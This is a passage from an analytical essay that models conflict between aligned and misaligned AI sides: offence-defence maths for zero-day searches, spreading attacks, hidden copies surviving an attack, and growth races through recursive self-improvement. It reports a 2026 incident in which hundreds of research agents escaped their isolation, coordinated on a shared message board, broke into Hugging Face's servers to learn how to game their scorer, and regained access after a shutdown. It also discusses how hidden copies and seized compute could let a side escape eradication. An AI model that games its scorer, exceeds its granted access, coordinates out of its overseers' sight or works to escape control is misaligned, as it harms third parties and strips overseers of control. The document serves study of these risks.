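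An attacker can also try many gaps, while the defender has to protect them all. With 100 gaps and a 1% chance of getting through each, the attacker's chance of getting through at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 gaps, it is over 99%.

This gives the attacker a large advantage but raises decisiveness only a little. If the chance at each gap is small and proportional to the attacker's effort, an attacker with a 50% chance of getting in somewhere can raise it to 75% by doubling its effort. The ratio formula gives the same increase when m is about 1.6, compared with an m of 1 at each gap. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings of the balance between offence and defence, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of the task, none of which is the same as decisiveness.

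If both sides can attack, the side that strikes first has an advantage. Suppose two sides with equal resources take turns attacking until one succeeds and disables the other. If each attack has a 63% chance of success, the side that starts wins 73% of the time. If each has a 5% chance, it wins 51% of the time. In both cases, one side is certain to be eliminated eventually.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

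Under the ratio formula, the expected outcome stays the same if both sides double their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked when this is wrong. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the Michelle Garfinkel who wrote the survey with Skaperdas.) Their more general contest success function, F(A, D), gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D.

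Their main cyber example is the search for *zero days*, flaws that the makers and users of a program don't know about. A system contains N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

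With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker gets 9 zero days if each side finds 10 flaws, 25 if each finds 50, 9 if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. At low levels of effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but because the number of flaws is finite, the defender eventually finds nearly all of them.

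Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. The defender can stop an attack at any point that it covers fully, it can eventually cover every point, the attacker can exploit gaps before then, and the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at some point. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where the defender's line has gaps until it is fully manned. Missile attacks on a ship probably break the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they covered every point. If each interceptor stops its missile half the time, an average of 10 missiles get through when each side fires 20, and 100 get through when each side fires 200. Drones can hover and coordinate, so they think it plausible, though far from certain, that a defender could fill the air around a target with them.

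The zero-day model is based on the number of flaws, but the defender has to do much better when a single flaw can settle the conflict. If each side has a 99% chance of finding each of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has a 63% chance of holding at least one that the defender missed. That chance falls below 10% only when both sides find 99.9% of the flaws.

The model also leaves out new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence would be favoured in the long run if automated tools let defenders find large majorities of their flaws faster than new software adds them. Defenders would also have to use the tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organisations that lag behind in security, notes that an attacker who invests will gain an advantage over a defender who does not. In the zero-day model, such an attacker finds more flaws until it holds all 100. Defensive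 research can also help attackers directly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that it may shift the balance in ways that are hard to predict.

### Two rivals that search the same software

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has one attacker and one defender. Aligned and misaligned AI systems would probably each attack and defend, and they may well run on the same operating systems. Each flaw a side finds would then help it both attack the other side and patch its own systems. The table applies the zero-day model in both directions, with 100 flaws in the shared software. The larger side puts in four times as much effort as the smaller side, as in the 80:20 split of compute, until it has found every flaw. The last column gives the value of m at which the ratio formula would produce the same ratio of usable flaws from the same ratio of efforts.

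| Flaws found (larger, smaller) | Flaws the larger side can use | Flaws the smaller side can use | Equivalent m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40, 10 | 36 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 80, 20 | 64 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 96, 24 | 73 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 100, 25 | 75 | 0 | no limit |
| 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | none (neither can attack) |

If the odds of winning follow the number of usable flaws, the conflict becomes more decisive as both sides invest more, even if the ratio of their efforts stays the same. At low effort, m is close to 1, the point at which an advantage just begins to compound in the simplest repeated model. As effort grows, the larger side can repair almost every flaw its rival might use, while the rival remains exposed. Diminishing returns to searching slow this process but do not prevent it. If the smaller side has found 63% of the flaws and the larger side, with four times the effort, has found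 98%, the larger side has 31 times as many usable flaws, which gives an m of about 2.5.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender benefits if the two sides tend to discover the same flaws, which they thought might happen with highly optimised tools. When both sides attack and defend, this helps the larger one. For example, if the larger side finds 40 flaws, the smaller side finds ten, and both find them in the same order, the larger side has found all ten of the smaller side's flaws. Once each side has patched the flaws it knows about, the larger side can still use 30 and the smaller side none. AI systems descended from the same model are likely to search for flaws in similar ways.

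In the last row, the conflict stops being decisive because both sides have run out of flaws to find. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes the related point that near a performance ceiling, defenders can no longer count on having the better model, so their safety depends on whether the capability favours offence or defence. For example, a protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had designed.

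### The race between spreading and patching

Using an exploit tends to reveal it, and the defender can then patch the machines the attacker has not yet reached. Suppose the attacker captures machines at one steady rate and the defender patches the rest at another. If the attacker is four times as fast, it captures 80% of the machines, and if they are equally fast, it captures half. This is the ratio formula with m = 1 and speeds in place of efforts.

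The race becomes much more decisive if captured machines help to capture others. Suppose the attacker starts with one machine in a thousand. Let s be the number of others that each captured machine would at first capture in the average time the defender takes to patch a machine. The final captured share x then satisfies

s(1 − x) = ln(1000x)

The attacker ends with 0.7% of the machines when its speed s is 2, 4.6% when s is 4, 29% when s is 8 and 60% when s is 16. Doubling s from 4 to 8 multiplies the attacker's odds of capturing any one machine by more than eight, which corresponds to an m of about 3.

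Layers of defence also make relative speed important. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models many attacks that each have to get past several defences before the defender detects them, and finds that small changes in relative speed matter as much as exponential changes in the number of attacks. In a simplified version, 1,000 attacks each face ten layers, and at each layer an attack is as likely to get through as to be caught. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 62%. Doubling the number of attacks raises this to 86%, while doubling their speed makes a breach almost certain. Halving their speed lowers the chance to less than 2%.

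If defence depends on people and attack does not, faster AI makes elimination more likely. But defenders can slow some things down by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting the speed of data transfers or locking accounts. Attackers also often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

Seizing compute strengthens the attacker as well as weakening the defender. In the 80:20 split, an attack that disables 30 of the larger side's units leaves 50 against 20, and the smaller side's chance of winning at m = 2 rises from 6% to 14%. If the smaller side can use those 30 units itself, the two sides are level at 50 each. To do so, it needs a copy of its model on the captured machines and hardware that can run it, which for the largest models usually means specialised chips. An attacker that captures ordinary web servers gains machines to operate from, but little extra capacity to run its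 models.

### What survives an attack

A defeated side needs only one surviving copy, just as an attacker needs only one gap. If 100 hidden copies of an AI system exist and the victor finds each independently with a probability of 99%, at least one survives 63% of the time. To reduce this below 10%, the victor has to find each copy with a probability of about 99.9%. Hidden copies prevent permanent extinction more reliably than they prevent defeat, however, because a stored copy does nothing until someone or something runs it, and a side that restarts with very little compute is in a poor position to fight if m is above 1.

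Disconnected systems are a refuge like the one that raised the threshold for compounding in the repeated model. They protect a side only while they stay disconnected, which limits what they can do. Variety among systems also has a drawback, because each design needs its own maintenance, and a side that divides its effort among ten designs can search each one less thoroughly for vulnerabilities.

*Attribution*, or working out who carried out an attack, can bring others into the conflict. Suppose the larger side's 80 units belong to four separate owners with 20 each. A misaligned side with 20 units has an even chance against one owner if the others don't notice the attack. If the other three join the defender, the attacker's chance at m = 2 falls to 6%. Attribution only helps if it comes before the attack succeeds.

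### What the tests of attacking agents measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures offensive ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a 32-step attack on a company's network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the compute the agents used, with no sign of levelling off.

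In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a model from the American company Anthropic did significantly better on such attacks than earlier models. A later version completed the company range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the industrial range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company range in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that one model is better than the other, but both can sometimes finish the whole attack.

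The compute an attack needs grows faster than its length, measured by how long it would take a human expert. The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports AISI's analysis of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. An agent uses thousands of *tokens*, the units of text that a model processes, on a task that takes an expert a minute. It uses millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. If a week means 40 working hours, four times as many tokens allow an agent to complete tasks only a little over twice as long. This is a modest return unless the rival's defences fall to any attack of a certain length. In that case, a small difference in compute can decide whether a side wins or gains nothing.

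AISI also found that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by testing an exploit, and hardly at all where feedback is missing or late. An attacker learns quickly whether an exploit works, while a defender who finds no more flaws can't tell whether any remain, so extra compute may help attackers more than defenders. It also helps defenders, though. When AISI used several advanced models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, all of them found problems worth fixing, and AISI expected them to find more with larger token budgets.

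None of these results gives a value of m. The agents on AISI's ranges faced no active defenders or detection systems, according to a summary on LLM Pentest Papers, a website about AI and hacking. Their progress rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, as the Elo ratings of board-game programs do. But m can be calculated directly from Elo ratings because they predict the odds of beating an opponent, whereas the number of steps completed measures progress through a network that doesn't respond. The same increase in steps could be a large gain against a slow defender and no gain against one that detects the attack early.

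### Agents that attack and defend

Contests between automated attackers and defenders come closer to the models. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seven systems looked for flaws in the same programs, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies without human help. They earned points over many rounds, and no successful attack removed a rival from the contest, so a losing system could always recover.

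In *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) used AI agents in 23 attack/defense contests. Defending agents patched a flaw 54% of the time, while attacking agents gained initial access 28% of the time. The defenders' lead disappeared under stricter definitions of success. They patched a flaw and kept their service running only 24% of the time, and they patched a flaw, kept their service running and prevented every intrusion 15% of the time. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28%.

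The result shows how much the apparent balance depends on what the defender has to protect. It doesn't show how decisive such contests are, because that would require giving one side more compute than the other and recording how often that side won.

### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved real systems and defenders who fought back. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that was being tested for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared place to leave messages. About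 1,200 agents used it to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack.

Many of these agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers in all.

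Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The two companies then found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Attribution brought in others, including the security firm CrowdStrike and the maker of the software through which the agents had escaped, but only a week after the attack had ended. An attack that aimed to destroy Hugging Face's systems would have had time to do so.

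The incident also shows that removing attackers from a system is harder than shutting the system down. OpenAI replaced the compromised service on 6 July, which erased the agents' earlier messages, but two days later agents in new tests had found another way to communicate. On 19 July, agents that ran a different model and were not hidden copies of the earlier ones used access material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own service.

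There is less evidence that the agents gained strength from the machines they captured. They used a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, as a base for reaching other systems. OpenAI says they used it to relay requests and pass on results, and does not mention them running further copies of the model on it, which would have added to their numbers.

More agents did lead to more success in some respects. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. After one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced the method and shared its version with the group. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours, including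 over 90% of the 533 already active on the message board.

Individual agents still made the main discoveries. The agent that found this first way in had also found working Hugging Face credentials the day before, and a different agent was the first to run commands there. This fits the toy model in which each copy is another draw and the best draw wins, which would make m equal to 1 for the number of copies. Sharing results could raise m above 1, because every agent can then build on the best draw so far.

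Several things limited what the extra agents achieved. They duplicated one another's work, overwrote shared files and at least once accidentally impersonated another agent. The most damaging problem was a shared mistake. The agents had worked out the answers that would have passed their tests, but did not rely on them because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, a check OpenAI had not built. Hundreds of copies working together never corrected this error, and by 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, probably because an outside process shut them down.

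METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the attacking agents and how much it distracted them. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on other AI agents to read over a thousand very long transcripts. They warn that these readers made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the attackers were. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the attackers' return on 19 July.

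Even complete records of a single attack would not show how success depends on the number of agents. Estimating m for copies would require running the same attack with, say, 100, 400 and 1,600 agents, many times each, against defenders whose compute stays fixed.

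## Can one side win by outgrowing the other, without fighting?

One side can outgrow another without fighting if growth speeds up as a side gets bigger. The larger side's lead then widens by itself, as it does in the simplest repeated conflict when decisiveness (m) is above 1. Estimates from 2026 put the feedback from AI research near this threshold but differ on whether it is above or below. Ideas spreading between rivals could close a gap that growth alone would widen. An outgrown side may still be richer than it was at the start, and it disappears only if it loses something it needs to survive. The calculations below are independent unless a source is cited.

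### The threshold for growth

Suppose that a side's resources R grow at a speed that depends on how large they already are:

dR/dt = a·R^g

The constant a is the same for both sides, and g measures how strongly growth depends on size. A side with resources R grows at a proportional rate of a·R^(g−1). If g is 1, both sides grow at the same proportional rate, so the ratio between them never changes. If g is below 1, the larger side has the lower rate and the ratio shrinks. If g is above 1, the larger side has the higher rate and the ratio widens.

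When a leader that started with 60 units reaches 600, a follower that started with 40 has 532 if g is 0.5, 400 if g is 1, and 100 if g is 2. At g = 2 the equation has the solution R = R₀/(1 − aR₀t), where R₀ is the starting amount, so the leader's resources grow without limit as t approaches 1/(60a). Over the same period the follower's resources only triple, to 40/(1 − 40/60) = 120, and its share of the total falls toward zero.

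No real economy can grow without limit, but a lead can become very large well before growth reaches its limits. A footnote to the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives an example. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the smaller one is about 14 years behind. If growth then accelerates and both follow the same path, the smaller one stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large.

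Above the threshold, a leader can also spend some of its resources on other goals and still extend its lead, which matters for aligned systems that serve humans. At g = 2, a side with 60 units keeps pulling away from a side with 40 if it gives up less than a third of its growth. With 80 units against 20, it can give up almost three quarters. At g = 1.2, these limits fall to about 8% and 24%. At g = 1, a leader that gives up any growth eventually loses its lead.

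### Robots that build robots

Reinvestment alone gives a g of 1. If a factory can build another factory in a year, two factories can build two more, and the growth rate stays the same. For g to exceed 1, the economy must also become more productive as it grows, for example through economies of scale or because people and machines learn from what they have already made. Inputs that can't grow, such as land, lower g.

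A standard production function combines these effects. Suppose that fixed inputs account for 20% of the value of output, and that the cost of making things halves with every n doublings of the economy. Then g is 0.8 + 1/n, which is about 1.13 if costs halve every three doublings, exactly 1 if they halve every five, and 0.9 if they halve every ten. Moderate changes in how fast people learn can therefore determine whether a lead grows or shrinks.

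Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* how fast such growth could be once AI can direct physical work. In their account, AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, and eventually very small machines would do the building.

For the robot stage, they started from American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its physical capital each year. Capital that only reproduced itself would therefore double in about two years. They expected better management by AI to cut this to about a year, and thought doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days. They called the note rough, and warned that one type of equipment that is slow to improve could hold back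 everything else.

Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they expected the growth rate of robots to double after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. This implies a g between 2 and 1.2. The table applies these values to sides that start at 60 and 40.

| Robot doublings before the growth rate doubles | g | Doublings the leader needs for a 99-to-1 lead | Lead when the leader has grown 10,000-fold |
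|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 5,000 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 14 | 70 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 21 | 8.5 to 1 |

The last column matters because growth on Earth has a ceiling. Davidson and Hadshar think that energy, not raw materials, would set that ceiling, and that world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. So at g = 1.2, the leader would reach the ceiling with a large but not overwhelming lead. Their range for g also leaves out fixed inputs, so it is probably too high for the later stages, when energy becomes scarce.

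Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, described a different method that gives a similar starting speed in Moorhouse's interview with him for Forethought's podcast, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). He used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that an economy with free labour would double roughly every year. One reader who reposted the interview objected that such analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection seems right, since estimates of what machines could do leave out whether anyone would build them at that pace.

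### AI that improves AI

Software can grow faster than factories because a company can put a better AI system to work on the next one almost immediately. Better software is also equivalent to more compute, since an algorithm that needs half as much compute doubles what a side can do with its chips. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this feedback does not guarantee acceleration, and lists compute, energy, data, hardware, the pace of experiments and diminishing returns as possible limits.

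Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask by what percentage the speed of algorithmic progress rises when the level of algorithms rises by 1%, which is g under another name. As before, progress accelerates if g is above 1, even without more researchers and chips, but fizzles out if g is below 1 unless companies keep adding them.

To find out where AI research stands, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI models. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year in recent years, so they assumed that 1% more research effort produces about 1% more efficiency. Judging by past models, about 15% more efficiency adds one point to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research about 15% more productive.

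Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model that the company released with its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over the period may understate what the newest models add.

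Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the loop into AI systems becoming able to do a larger share of research tasks and AI systems doing each task with less compute. The paper finds that each part has its own return to research, and that both returns must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only the range of tasks grows, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work.

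He estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random, acceleration followed in 49% of cases. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to acceleration, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the 49% is probably more of an upper estimate than a central one.

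Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more inclined to expect acceleration. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research after full automation. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But they agree that AI research has not reached the threshold yet, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether compute for experiments would be a bottleneck. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what happens after automation, which nobody has observed yet.

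Acceleration can also end. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models research that gets harder as it nears the limits of a given approach. The model uses the ratio of how strongly an improvement feeds into further improvements to how fast the remaining ones get harder to find. Like the reproduction number of a disease, this ratio can rise above 1 for a while and then fall below it again. A leader would have only the period when the ratio is above 1 to build up a lead.

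In his model with several laboratories, two laboratories can accelerate together while the gap between them closes. Suppose that each unit of improvement in either laboratory leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 in its rival. Neither could accelerate alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. The gap closes because each unit of lead produces 0.7 units for the leader and 0.4 for the follower, which leaves a lead of only 0.3. If the leader stopped sharing to keep its lead, its reproduction number would fall to 0.7 and it would stop accelerating.

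### One country against the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative. His charts use the g = 2 equation, and in the simplest version the largest economy ends up with over 99% of world output. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

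Davidson then considers objections, starting with trade. Countries that trade grow as one economy, so if the United States has 25% of world output, the others can form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, the United States would have 72%. The United States and its allies together already have slightly more than half.

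No country makes everything it needs, however. The United States could not produce advanced chips without ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Each country's share would stay the same, and economies that double every year or faster would soon make up the loss. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

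Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Copying is easier than inventing, and followers can learn from products they buy. AI is also worth most when combined with workers and factories, most of which are outside the leading country, so American AI companies competing for customers would help build advanced robots in Germany, for example. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending existing export controls on chips to hold back authoritarian states. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one.

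How much copying helps a follower depends on whether copying speeds up along with invention. If a follower is always six months behind, a leader that doubles its output every year is 1.4 times as large, and one that doubles every month is 64 times as large. If the delay shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the ratio stays the same. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that the delay would stay roughly constant, because human engineers would still take months to work out how a product made by far more capable AI systems works, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the followers would have good AI systems too. They agreed that the outcome depends on how far behind those systems would be. The commenter thought that a lead of months might be enough even for a small country, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

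A company could in theory do the same. In Davidson's example, a firm with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and doubles it every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. He thought this plausible but unlikely, since he expected the first doublings to take about a year. A commenter pointed out that a starting doubling time of about 2.4 months would be enough if growth accelerated along the way, and Davidson later considered the scenario somewhat more likely.

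Such leads may be temporary, because followers catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A coalition that outgrows its rivals might not be stable either. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this may refuse to join the first coalition, unless they share an ideology or can make binding promises.

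### When growth becomes a contest

If the two sides have separate economies, the leader's growth takes nothing from the follower. But they usually buy from the same suppliers and sell to the same customers, so growth becomes a contest even without force.

Suppose both sides need chips, only 100 are for sale, and each side spends the same fraction of its resources on them. The sides then receive chips in proportion to their resources, as in the ratio formula at m = 1. If they start with 60 and 40 units of resources and grow at g = 2, the follower can buy 40 chips at first. By the time the leader has 2,160 units, the follower has grown from 40 to 114 but can buy only five chips. If it needs more than five to keep its systems running, it has fallen below its viability minimum despite its growth. A chip shortage would slow both sides, so the follower's share would probably fall more slowly than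 this, and manufacturers would make more chips if they could. A follower that already owns its chips and power plants does not have to outbid anyone for them.

Sales can be more decisive than purchases. If two AI companies spend all their revenue on compute and customers spend in proportion to each company's compute, a lead of 1.5 to 1 stays the same. But customers often want only the best product. If the revenue ratio is the square of the compute ratio, the same lead grows to 25.6 to 1 in three rounds, as in the repeated conflict at m = 2. The follower may hold out longer than this suggests, because investors, not customers, fund most of AI companies' spending, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

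Exclusion from trade can do more harm than competition. In Davidson's example, the end of trade cut everyone's output by the same proportion, but if the leader controls the essential products, only the follower suffers. Suppose the follower's resources fall by two thirds, from 40 units to about 13, while the leader keeps its 60. At g = 2, the follower then reaches only 17 units by the time the leader's resources grow without limit, compared with 120 if it had kept its 40. Export controls on chips are a milder version of this. Exclusion can also work against a leader, because a company such as ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait a few months and deal with the rival instead.

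A lead in resources can also make up for low decisiveness if the sides do fight. If both spend everything they have, a side with 60 units against 40 needs a decisiveness m of about 12 to have odds of 128 to 1. After it has grown to 128 times its rival's size, an m of 1 is enough. Even at m = 0.5, the rival would win only 8% of the time. A leader that is outgrowing its rival can therefore postpone the conflict until it would probably win at almost any level of decisiveness, which gives the follower a reason to fight early. The follower would still benefit if the leader held back, since in the common-pool model a tiny side can take a large amount from a rich one that keeps most of its resources in production.

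Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson that a larger economy doesn't necessarily give a country control over others. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he should have addressed this, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which might eventually allow the leader to disable a rival's nuclear forces. So outgrowing a nuclear power would not be enough by itself to eliminate it.

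### When falling behind becomes fatal

A side that owns everything it needs can survive even if it falls behind indefinitely. Its share of the total goes to zero, but its own resources keep growing. It may lose influence over the future, which matters a great deal if the two sides want different things.

But upkeep can eliminate the smaller side without any contact with its rival. AI systems need electricity, and their owners have to replace worn-out chips. Suppose that in every period each side gains R²/100 from growth, so that g is 2, and loses half its resources to upkeep. A side with 60 units gains 36 and loses 30, so it grows. A side with 40 gains 16 and loses 20, so it shrinks, and it loses a larger fraction each period until it dies out. Below a threshold of 50 units, a side can survive only by finding help or cutting its upkeep. If the side with 40 halved its upkeep, its threshold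 would fall to 25 and it would grow again.

Below the growth threshold, the smaller side catches up under the same upkeep. If growth is 5√R in each period, so that g is 0.5, the side with 60 units gains 39 and loses 30 to upkeep, while the side with 40 gains 32 and loses 20. Both approach 100 units, whatever they started with.
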